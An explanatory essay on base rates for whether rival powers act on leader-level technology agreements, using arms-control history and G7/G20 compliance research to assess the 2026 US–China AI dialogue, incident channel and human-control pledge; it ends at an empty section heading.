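# How often rival powers carry out the technology agreements their leaders make, and what this implies for AI

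## Why forecasters count old agreements between rivals

Rival powers are states that plan for military conflict with each other or compete openly for strategic advantage. They have long made agreements about technology, such as how many missiles each side may keep, which telephone line their leaders will use in a crisis, and what each may sell abroad. A leader-level agreement is a promise of this kind that heads of state or government make, sign or jointly announce, whatever its legal form. Some of these promises led to dismantled missiles and working telephone lines, while others led to no action that an outsider could find. One way to judge a new promise is to count how often past ones were followed by action.

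In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump of the United States and Xi Jinping of China agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI (the US–China AI dialogue), according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced the talks again and added a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents (the incident channel), according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (the human-control pledge), according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A forecaster has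 to estimate how likely these agreements are to lead to action. The hardest part is estimating the likelihood of verifiable action, meaning action that the other side or a third party can check by means agreed in advance.

### The inside view and the outside view

One approach is to study the case itself, including what each side wants, what the two presidents said, and where the technology is heading. Forecasters call this the inside view. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, took this approach in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Kreps reasoned that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very hard. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, read the same summit more hopefully in ABC News' *China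 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the calmer relationship last. Both readings are sensible, but neither comes with a probability, and someone who finds both persuasive has no obvious way to weigh them against each other.

A forecaster who takes the outside view starts with how similar past cases ended. Those cases are the reference class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate up or down from there, based on the details of the new case.

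The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, separated what a forecaster knows about the single case from what the forecaster knows about the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. With a new novel, the author, style and plot belong to the single case, and the usual sales of novels are the distribution. People rely on the single case even when the evidence about it is scanty, Kahneman and Tversky argued, and the result in planning is what they named the planning fallacy: chronic underestimates of time and cost. (They wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach; the terms inside and outside view came later.)

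Their explanation of the fallacy is partly arithmetical. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be substantial, and people are bad at estimating it by intuition. The incident channel also depends on several things going right. Two governments must agree on what an incident is, install a line, staff both ends, give the staff authority to answer, and use the line when something goes wrong. If each step independently had an 85% chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance of all five would be 44%.

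Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to combine the two kinds of information. The forecast should lie between the class average and the intuitive estimate, and the less predictable the outcome, the closer it should lie to the average. With *b* for the base rate, *g* for the gut estimate, and *r* for predictability on a scale from 0 to 1, that amounts to

forecast = *b* + *r*(*g* − *b*).

Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30% of similar promises led to action, that news from a summit makes a forecaster feel 80% sure this one will too, and that such feelings have predicted outcomes poorly, so *r* is 0.2. The forecast is then 40%.

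The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a routine for forecasting large construction projects. His paper *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) retells a story of Kahneman's in which one person gives both forecasts. Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. Its members, including a curriculum expert, guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

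In Flyvbjerg's version, the planner chooses a class of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, in constant prices. The method's first practical use was in October 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected to spend about £320 million, including a base cost of £255 million and £64 million for contingencies and optimism. The engineering firm Ove Arup instead added 57% to the base cost, the margin that would have kept four out of five past rail projects within budget, for a total of £400 million. For an even chance of staying within budget, the margin would have been 40% and the total £357 million.

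The evidence that such forecasts are better is decent but not overwhelming. Kahneman and Tversky said that their procedure had not been systematically evaluated. Flyvbjerg cites later experiments in its favour, but he also helped design the British government's cost margins, so he is not a neutral judge. Edinburgh was not a clean test, because the city eventually opened only one shortened line, in 2014, for £776 million. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) lists London's Crossrail railway, at £16 billion, as the most expensive project to have gone through the procedure. Crossrail opened in 2022, more than three years late and at a cost of nearly £19 billion, which shows that a correction based on the usual overrun can still be too small.

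There is still a good reason to apply the method to diplomacy. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from "strategic misrepresentation," in which promoters deliberately skew their forecasts to win approval and money. Leaders at a summit have a similar incentive to exaggerate. Each gains at home from an announcement that sounds large, and if nothing follows, the embarrassment is usually small and a couple of years away. The record of past announcements already includes the effects of both optimism and exaggeration, so a forecaster who counts outcomes doesn't need to separate them.

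AI may be too new to resemble any past case. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasting problems are essentially unique, and Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. But Kahneman and Tversky also suggested a partial remedy, forecasting a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which two unlike products overran their budgets can be compared even when their development costs can't. Similarly, a limit on missiles and a telephone line for AI incidents have little in common, but one can ask of both whether the governments did what they had promised. Even with this remedy, forecasters have far fewer promises between rival leaders to count than the 172 finished road projects Flyvbjerg could draw on, and people can reasonably disagree about which promises belong in the class.

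### The forms a promise can take

A treaty is the most formal kind of promise between states. Its terms usually become binding only after the states that signed it ratify it, which means formally accepting it after getting whatever approval their constitutions require. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty then enters into force, meaning that its obligations begin to apply, at a time set in its text, often when the two sides exchange their ratification documents. Some signed treaties never enter into force. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, but the US Senate never voted on it.

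An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without that Senate vote, so it can take effect much faster. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow took effect the day it was signed.

Joint statements usually carry only political weight, but both governments have at least approved the same words. A readout is one government's own account of a meeting, so the other government hasn't approved its wording. After the September 2026 summit, each side issued its own statement, and ABC News noted that the Chinese one filled a single page and was short on detail. The two accounts agree on the main points. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list from the Chinese state news agency, and the White House's fact sheet both include the dialogue, a meeting in November and the incident channel.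 The accounts differ on a smaller point, the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list, published within a day, uses "AI" throughout.

Matching readouts from both governments are fairly strong evidence that a promise exists, and a claim in only one readout deserves more suspicion. After the May meeting, the White House said the presidents had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. By September Xinhua did list an understanding on Iran, but a milder one, that Iran should honor its own commitment.

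The only source for the human-control pledge is one official speaking on television, which is weaker evidence than a readout. AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the pledge in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no major military operation should start without a human being involved. A drone that picks a single target by itself would break the first version but probably not the second. Without a text, nobody outside the room can say which version the presidents accepted, if they distinguished between them at all.

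Promises differ in how finished they are as well as in legal form. A signed text is a finished agreement with stated obligations, and usually comes at the end of a negotiation. A statement of intent announces that the sides will talk, negotiate, set something up or observe a principle. The 2026 promises on AI are all statements of intent. So is another line in Xinhua's list, in which the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Judging these by the record of ratified treaties would mean comparing promises made at the start of a negotiation with agreements reached at the end of one.

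### What verification means

In arms control, verification means checking whether each side is keeping its promises. It usually begins with an exchange of data, in which each side declares what it has and where. Inspectors then visit some of the declared places and compare what they find with the declaration. Each side also uses satellites to look for anything the other didn't declare, and since 1972 several treaties have banned the parties from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, combined all these methods, with fresh data every six months and up to 18 inspections a year. The methods work best together because a declaration may be false, inspectors can only visit places they know about, and a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't count the warheads on the missile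 inside.

All this suits objects that are large and slow to move. Some of the AI promises are also easy enough to check. Both delegations know whether the dialogue has met, and either side can test the incident channel by calling. But inspectors have very little to examine under the human-control pledge, because a program that recommends a strike may run on the same computer as one that orders it, and an operator could replace one with the other after the inspectors leave.

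### Why rivals are a special case

No police force enforces international agreements. In a review of the research, *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) observes that central enforcement is unlikely and that governments generally keep the right to interpret their own obligations. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it as a general rule. Simmons also describes a school of thought in which governments keep agreements even without enforcement, because a reputation for breaking them does harm in the long run. In this view, compliance is more likely where a small group of states deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others are doing, as in the European Union.

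Rivals deal with each other repeatedly too, but they see less, and each gains if only the other keeps the promise. A textbook model from game theory shows how the two problems interact. Suppose that in every period mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and mutual disregard is worth 1, while a side that cheats on a partner who keeps the promise gets 5. Cheating pays today. It may not pay over time, if discovery ends the agreement for good and leaves both sides with 1 from then on. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one, and *k* the number of periods before the other side notices. Keeping the promise is then worthwhile only if

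*d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the other side notices after one period, *d* has to be at least 0.5. If it takes five periods, *d* has to be at least 0.87, which requires a lot of patience from a leader who may be out of office by then.

Detecting violations sooner would help, but inspections can also reveal a country's weaknesses to its rival. Inspectors who confirm that a missile is at its declared location also learn how to find it and how well its owners guard it, which would help an attacker. Similarly, anyone able to confirm how a military AI system reaches its decisions would probably learn something about how to fool it. Two governments can therefore both want an agreement kept and still refuse the inspections needed to verify it.

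Some scholars doubt that promises have much effect on what states do. Simmons cites Hans Morgenthau, a leading figure of the realist school, which explains relations between states by power and interest. Morgenthau granted that states had mostly observed international law, but attributed this to coinciding interests or the balance of power. If that is right, leaders tend to promise what they would have done anyway, and even a high rate of kept promises would be poor evidence that promising changes behaviour. This matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to hold a summit, but much less to a forecaster, who wants to know whether action will follow the announcement, whatever the cause.

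Simmons notes that it is far from clear what the denominator of a compliance rate would be, since no one can list every act that a rule might have governed. Scholars looking at the same conduct have disagreed sharply about whether most foreign policy follows the rules. Counting leaders' announcements avoids part of this problem, because each one has a date and at least one government that published it, so a researcher can list them. The researcher still has to decide which announcements to include and what a government must do to count as having carried one out.

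## Deciding what counts as a promise and as implementation

The count of past cases uses rules written for the purpose, and another researcher could reasonably draw some of the lines elsewhere.

### Which promises enter the count

A summit is too big a unit to score, because leaders usually agree on several things at once and carry out only some of them. Joshi, Quinn and Regan (2015) faced the same problem with agreements that end civil wars, and tracked 51 kinds of provision in 34 agreements for up to ten years after each signing. The Peace Accords Matrix, the project behind that dataset, gave Côte d'Ivoire's 2003 accord only 44.44 out of 100 after three years, although parliament had passed the required amnesty within seven months (*The Linas-Marcoussis Agreement*). The unit here is therefore a single promise. If governments could keep one part of a sentence and break another, the sentence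 counts as two promises.

The main count includes a promise if leaders of rival powers made it, it concerns a technology, and it names something that people could observe happening or not. A promise that fails only one of these tests, such as one made by ministers instead of leaders, is a near-class case, which gets a score but stays out of the main count.

"Concerns a technology" covers what states build, test, use, sell or share, and the technical links between them, such as hotlines, but not ordinary trade. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed a Chinese commitment to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. That commitment is easy to check, but it is excluded because it has nothing to do with technology. The 200 Boeing jets on the same list are harder to classify, but they are also excluded because an order for finished aircraft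 neither limits a technology nor shares one.

Requiring a visible outcome excludes a lot of diplomatic language. The White House also said that China would "address U.S. concerns" about its restrictions on selling equipment for processing rare earths. Almost anything China did afterwards, including holding a meeting, would fit those words. Treaties can be just as vague. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to keep the number of their underground nuclear tests "to a minimum". Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out roughly 220 such tests and the Soviet Union roughly 278, and there is no way to tell whether either country kept its promise.

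### The four tests

Each promise that enters gets a score on four tests:

- Follow-up: the promised talks took place.
- Instrument: a text, body, law or channel took effect.
- Action: the governments did what they had promised.
- Verification: someone checked, by agreed means, that they had done it.

The possible scores are yes, no, not applicable and too early. Coders assign one score for the situation two years after the leaders made the promise and another for the situation five years after. Two years is long enough to hold talks and often to sign something. Five years always includes an American presidential election, so the later score often shows whether a promise lasted after the president who made it left office. A separate code records whether the promise is still in effect today.

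Coders follow a few rules in ambiguous cases. If leaders promised only to talk, the talks count under follow-up and the action test does not apply, because otherwise one meeting would pass both tests. If leaders agreed on no way of checking a promise, coders score verification as "no", unless both sides necessarily witness the promised act, such as a meeting. Scoring it "not applicable" would drop the least checkable promises from the calculation and make verification look more common than it is. A promise to refrain from something must have applied for at least a year before coders can score it as kept. Coders may use evidence that emerged after a deadline, but they may not count conduct that took place after it.

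Governments also don't have to pass the tests in order. The SALT II treaty fails the instrument test because it never entered into force, but it passes the action test because both sides complied with it until 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

### Why signed texts and statements of intent stay apart

Kapshuk (2021), who compared two major datasets of peace agreements, separates agreements that set an agenda or declare an intention from full agreements meant to end a conflict. The same division makes sense for technology agreements, because the finished text that leaders sign usually no longer contains proposals that one side could not accept.

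The rate of implementation can depend heavily on whether the count starts from statements of intent or from signed texts. Suppose that half of all statements of intent led to a signed text, and that governments acted on 80% of signed texts (both figures are invented). Then only 40% of statements would lead to action by that route, and a forecaster who applied the 80% figure to a new statement would be too optimistic by a factor of two. Counting only signed texts would also miss many failures, because talks that collapse don't produce one.

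### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Its main promise was that, from 31 March 1976, neither side would test a nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb (*Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). That promise satisfies every entry rule, and its scores are below.

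| Test | July 1976 (two years) | July 1979 (five years) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Instrument | No | No |
| Action | Too early | Yes |
| Verification | No (disputed) | No (disputed) |

The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after the signing, so it fails the instrument test at both deadlines, though it would pass with a deadline of twenty years. The test goes by the date that the parties themselves set, and Article IV says that the treaty enters into force when the two sides exchange ratification documents. Gregory van der Vink, a seismologist, and Christopher Paine, an arms control analyst, argue in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the treaty technically took effect at signing, because neither country had said it would not ratify and international law obliged both not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Both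 countries did have that obligation, but the test counts only entry into force under Article IV.

The score for action took longer to establish. According to FAS's short history, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each government announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit while ratification was pending. In 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Congress's own technical advisers were less sure. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. By the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed it. All of them fell within the scatter expected if every real yield had been at or below the limit.

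Differences in geology were one reason Soviet nuclear tests looked larger than they were. Analysts estimated yields from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet site transmits it strongly, so the same explosion produces a larger seismic signal there. The Nevada formula also put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributes false claims of Soviet cheating to the failure to correct for such differences.

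Using better estimates, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation, but not a few slight ones. The two governments had agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, so it is fair to code action as "yes." A coder relying on the official 1987 finding would have entered "no."

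Verification is the most debatable score. Each side was to monitor the other with its own equipment, mainly seismic stations outside the other's territory. A protocol also required them to exchange geological data and the yields of selected tests, so that each could calibrate its estimates. That exchange was due on ratification but took place only in June 1988. Without it, American analysts could record Soviet tests but could not tell whether the largest ones broke the limit, so the score is no. A coder could defend a yes, because Article II names only each side's own technical means and both sides used them. Stronger checks, with on-site inspectors for tests planned above 35 kilotons, became available in 1990.

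The treaty is still in effect. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists the United States as a party, and the treaty renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice. In February 2026 a senior American official said the country was ready to resume low-yield tests, as reported in AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). Such tests would end a decades-old moratorium but would not break the treaty's 150-kiloton limit.

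In the same document, Nixon and Brezhnev also promised to negotiate a companion agreement on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Talks began that October and produced a treaty that Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed in May 1976, so this promise gets a yes for both follow-up and action within two years, though the treaty too entered into force only in 1990. Nixon and Brezhnev also promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground tests. Formal talks on a full ban opened only in 1977, too late for the two-year mark but in time for the five-year one. Both were promises to negotiate, so they belong with the statements of intent even though they appear in a signed treaty.

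### Implementation, compliance and effect

Simmons uses "implementation" for the domestic rules that governments adopt to help them comply, and "compliance" for conduct that matches what the agreement prescribes. The count uses implementation more broadly, for any step that puts a promise into operation, and records those steps under follow-up and instrument. The action test measures compliance. None of the tests measures effect, which means that the promise caused the conduct. (Simmons also discusses "effectiveness", an agreement's impact on the underlying problem. States can comply fully with a badly designed pollution treaty and still have dirty air.)

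Compliance with the 150-kiloton limit was good, but the limit probably had only a modest effect. According to van der Vink and Paine, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, then raised the offer to 150 because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, so van der Vink and Paine conclude that 150 was chosen mainly because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. The delayed start also limited the disruption. For almost two years before the limit took effect, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the permitted yield. A director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied enough data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads.

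The American official who negotiated the later protocols, however, told the Senate committee that the limit was significant, since both countries had earlier tested at many times 150 kilotons. The rush to test before April 1976 partly supports him, because there would have been no reason to hurry if the limit did not affect planned tests. The treaty at least changed when the largest tests happened.

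According to Simmons, governments tend to sign agreements that match what they were already willing to do, which is a reason to expect many cases like this. Even if leaders keep most of the promises they choose to make, that would therefore not show that they would keep a much more demanding one.

### When only one side reports the promise

The Beijing summit raised a different problem, because Chinese statements did not affirm what the White House fact sheet of 17 May 2026 reported about Iran and North Korea. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had given his own account two days earlier in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He did not mention North Korea, and on Iran he described only China's position that Washington and Tehran should settle their disputes, including the nuclear one, by negotiation.

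A reporter later asked China's Foreign Ministry to confirm that the presidents shared the goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun neither confirmed nor denied it, replying that China's policy on the peninsula had "continuity and consistency" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026*, 2026). His reply probably wasn't an indirect yes, because China had stopped emphasizing denuclearization in its recent statements (Davenport, *Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization*, 2026).

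An evasive answer is not always a denial, though. On 15 May a reporter asked Guo about Trump's claim that China would buy 200 Boeing jets, and he answered that trade between the two countries was mutually beneficial (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026). Five days later China's commerce ministry announced the purchase (RTHK, *China announces purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft*, 2026).

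China made a one-sided claim of its own. Wang said his "impression" was that the United States does not accept Taiwan's moving toward independence. The White House fact sheet left Taiwan out entirely, as Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. (Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares the two accounts in detail.)

China's statement that it would buy settled the Boeing case, because China was the government that had to act. This suggests a rule that a promise enters the main count only if the government that has to act affirms it in its own name, in words that describe the same act, within three months. If both governments have to act, both must affirm it. Where their accounts overlap but differ in strength, coders score the weaker version. A promise that fails only this rule becomes a near-class case.

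The rule excludes the American claims about Iran and North Korea. Chinese state media listed a milder understanding on Iran in September, but it does not confirm the earlier American claim, because it came four months later and had different content. Even with Chinese confirmation, neither claim would count, since each describes a shared goal without specifying anything that either government will do. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, does credit Washington with securing China's alignment on some Iranian questions, "though not formally". That may describe China's preferences correctly, but alignment of this kind does not amount to a promise.

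The rule excludes claims that the other side never confirms. These probably fail more often than confirmed ones, so excluding them raises the base rate. A forecaster who faces a new one-sided claim should first estimate the chance that the other side will confirm it, then apply the rate for confirmed promises.

### Two coders

Careful people can disagree when they apply such rules to the same document. Kapshuk found differences between the two peace datasets and inconsistencies within each, and attributed them to categories with unclear boundaries. The usual safeguard is to have two people code every case separately, using the same rules and documents. They would decide which promises to include before looking up what happened to them, so that a famous success or failure could not influence the choice. They would also note the passage that supports each score.

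Comparing the two sets of scores shows how clear the rules are. Raw agreement is a flattering measure, because two people who often answer yes will agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of scores on which the coders agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 85 of 100 yes-or-no scores, and each answers yes 60 times. Chance alone would produce agreement on 52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), so kappa is about 0.69, which researchers generally regard as decent but not excellent.

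The coders would then go through their disagreements and correct any mistakes, such as a misread date. If a rule was unclear, they would rewrite it and apply the new version to every case. A third person would decide the remaining disagreements, but the record would keep both original scores, and the report would give the base rate with the disputed cases scored each way. So far, only one coder has scored the case histories that follow, so disputed scores, such as the one for verification of the test ban, are marked.

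## What published compliance scores measure

A forecaster could save time by using a published compliance rate instead of coding cases one at a time. Researchers have published rates for several kinds of international promise, but the rates range from about 25% to 96%, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count.

The best-known compliance rates come from the G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group, two networks of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto. They track whether members keep the promises their leaders make at annual summits. The G7 is seven rich democracies that are close allies, and the researchers score the European Union as an eighth member. The G20 also includes China, Russia, India and other large economies, so some of its members are rivals.

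### Half marks for work in progress

After each summit the researchers list the commitments in the leaders' official documents and pick out a small set that reflects the summit's main priorities. Analysts then search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the promise. The researchers average these scores and convert the result:

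percentage = (average score + 1) / 2.

Work in progress is therefore scored as 50%. The published rate would be 50% if every government had started on its promises and none had finished, but also if half the governments had done everything and the other half nothing.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made at the June 2025 summit in Canada. The average was +0.61 on a scale from −1 to +1, or 80%. The four previous summits scored between 90% and 96%. Stricter measures can be calculated from the report's table, which lists every member's score on every commitment. Of the 160 scores, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and 9 were −1, so members fully complied 66% of the time. Both members of a randomly chosen pair fully complied 49% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for a promise between two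 governments. All eight members fully complied with only four of the 20 commitments, or 20%.

The long-run average compliance score is 78% for the G7, according to Dobson in *G7 France*, a 2026 collection of briefings, and 71% for the G20, according to Kirton (2026) in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*. Rates of full compliance are lower, at 62% for the G7 and 54% for the G20, according to Rapson and Kirton in *AI for Global Governance*. If both pairs of figures describe similar data, about a third of all scores were for work in progress. The full-compliance rates match the action test more closely, because a government that has drafted a plan but not carried it out gets half credit in the Toronto scores and fails the action test.

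The averages also leave out most of what leaders promised. *G7/8 Commitments and Compliance* (Bracht and Nguyen, 2018) lists 1,712 commitments from the first ten G20 summits, of which researchers had scored 150, or 9%. (Despite the title, its table covers only the G20.) The sample isn't random, so the averages could be too high or too low. If it favors leaders' priorities, leaders may try harder to keep those promises, but they may also be the hardest to keep.

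A count that requires a visible outcome would exclude some of the scored commitments. In 2025, for example, the G7 leaders wrote that they "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East". This names no act that anyone could check, yet members averaged 81% on it. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. Anyone could check whether the roadmap existed, and no member got full marks.

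Technology commitments score about the same as others. Scott, in *G7 France*, reports 74% compliance with 22 G7 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum technology, and Kirton reports 75% for 19 digital commitments in the G20. In the 2025 G7 report, the two commitments that mention AI scored 88% each. One was to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI, and the other was to adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains. A government could probably comply with either by continuing something it already wanted to do, and neither limits AI. They are also a very small sample of the AI commitments leaders made at that summit, which by Scott's count numbered about 47.

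### Wording that goes with higher scores

Kirton and Rapson (2020), in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, used 5,407 scores for individual G20 members to test which features of a commitment predict compliance. Compliance was about 12% higher when leaders used strongly binding words, such as "pledge", than weaker ones, such as "support". It was about 4% higher when ministers met on the same subject, and 15% lower when the commitment contained a specific date.

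Rapson and Kirton found the same pattern in a larger dataset. Strongly binding language was associated with a 37% increase, a date with a 40% decrease, and a mention of money with a 55% decrease. These are probably changes in the odds rather than the probability, because some of the effects they publish for the G7 exceed 100%, and a 62% chance can't more than double. If so, adding a date would lower a 54% chance of full compliance to about 41%.

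Promises with deadlines probably score lower because failure is easier to see, not because governments try less. When a goal has no date, an analyst can nearly always find some sign of progress. This matters for forecasting verifiable action, because the promises that are easiest to check also score lower. Leaders may save binding language for things they have already decided to do, in which case copying it into another agreement would have no effect.

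The evidence on wording isn't entirely consistent, either. Kulik (2026), in *G7 France*, reports that the best-kept G7 commitments on gender equality included those that mobilised a specific sum of money. Economic conditions, summit characteristics and wording together account for only 7–8% of the variation in scores. Kirton and Rapson concede that this may mean leaders' actions are largely independent of what they promised at the summit.

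### An older and harsher scale

Earlier research on the G7 converts scores to percentages differently, which makes its results look much worse. George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, in *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975-1989* (1992), scored 209 economic promises from the first fifteen summits on a scale from −1 to +1, the same range Toronto uses. The average was +0.317. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, give this as 32% and conclude that leaders delivered roughly a third of what they had promised. Toronto's formula would convert the same average to 66%.

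| Promises scored | Average score | Converted to a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| G7, economic policy, 1975–89 | +0.32 | 66% |
| United States and Canada only, environment and development, 1988–95 | +0.43 | 72% |
| G20, all subjects, 2008–14 | +0.42 | 71% |
| G7, selected priorities, 2025 | +0.61 | 80% |

Most of the apparent gap between 32% and 78% disappears when both figures are put on the same scale. Kokotsis and Daniels list a compliance score of −13% for promises on biodiversity, so the percentages cannot be shares of promises kept.

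The rest of the gap may arise because von Furstenberg and Daniels used a stricter test. They mostly scored outcomes, such as a lower inflation rate, and gave credit according to how close each country came. Scores were high for international trade (+0.73) and energy (+0.66) but much lower for inflation (+0.22), which governments control only in part. A government that tried hard but missed its target could score badly on this test and well on Toronto's.

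### Alliances in wartime

Early studies of military alliances found that states joined their allies' wars only about 25% of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) pointed out that many alliance treaties apply only in particular circumstances, so a state that stays out of an ally's war may not have broken any promise. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. The later figure is higher because researchers had started reading what each treaty required, not because states had become more reliable.

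This is probably the most demanding of the published tests, because fighting in someone else's war is a heavy burden and failing to do so is hard to hide. The rate may even understate how reliable alliances are in general. An attacker has good reason to choose a victim whose allies it expects to stay out of the war, so wars tend to test the weaker alliances.

A large shift in power after states sign an alliance could make a violation more likely, because a state that has grown much stronger may no longer need its ally and one that has grown weaker may be unable to help. Rivals' agreements on a fast-moving technology face a similar difficulty, since a limit that suited both sides when they were level may no longer suit the one that pulls ahead.

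### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, examines what treaties achieve. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

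The studies measured very different outcomes, from child labour to migration. To make the results comparable, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). They then pooled the results and tested which treaty features were associated with better outcomes. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues did not. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Provisions for oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

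These findings are weaker evidence against security agreements than they sound. A Z-statistic combines the size of an effect with the precision of the study, so a useful treaty can score poorly if researchers have little data on it. The review also excludes two-party agreements such as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Oversight may matter more between two rivals, because each can respond to a violation without waiting for a committee to act. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties seemed to work better when fewer countries, perhaps under five, had negotiated them.

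Most importantly for a forecaster, every party may have kept a treaty that had no measurable effect. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the international whaling convention. Its members fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Good behaviour or easy promises?

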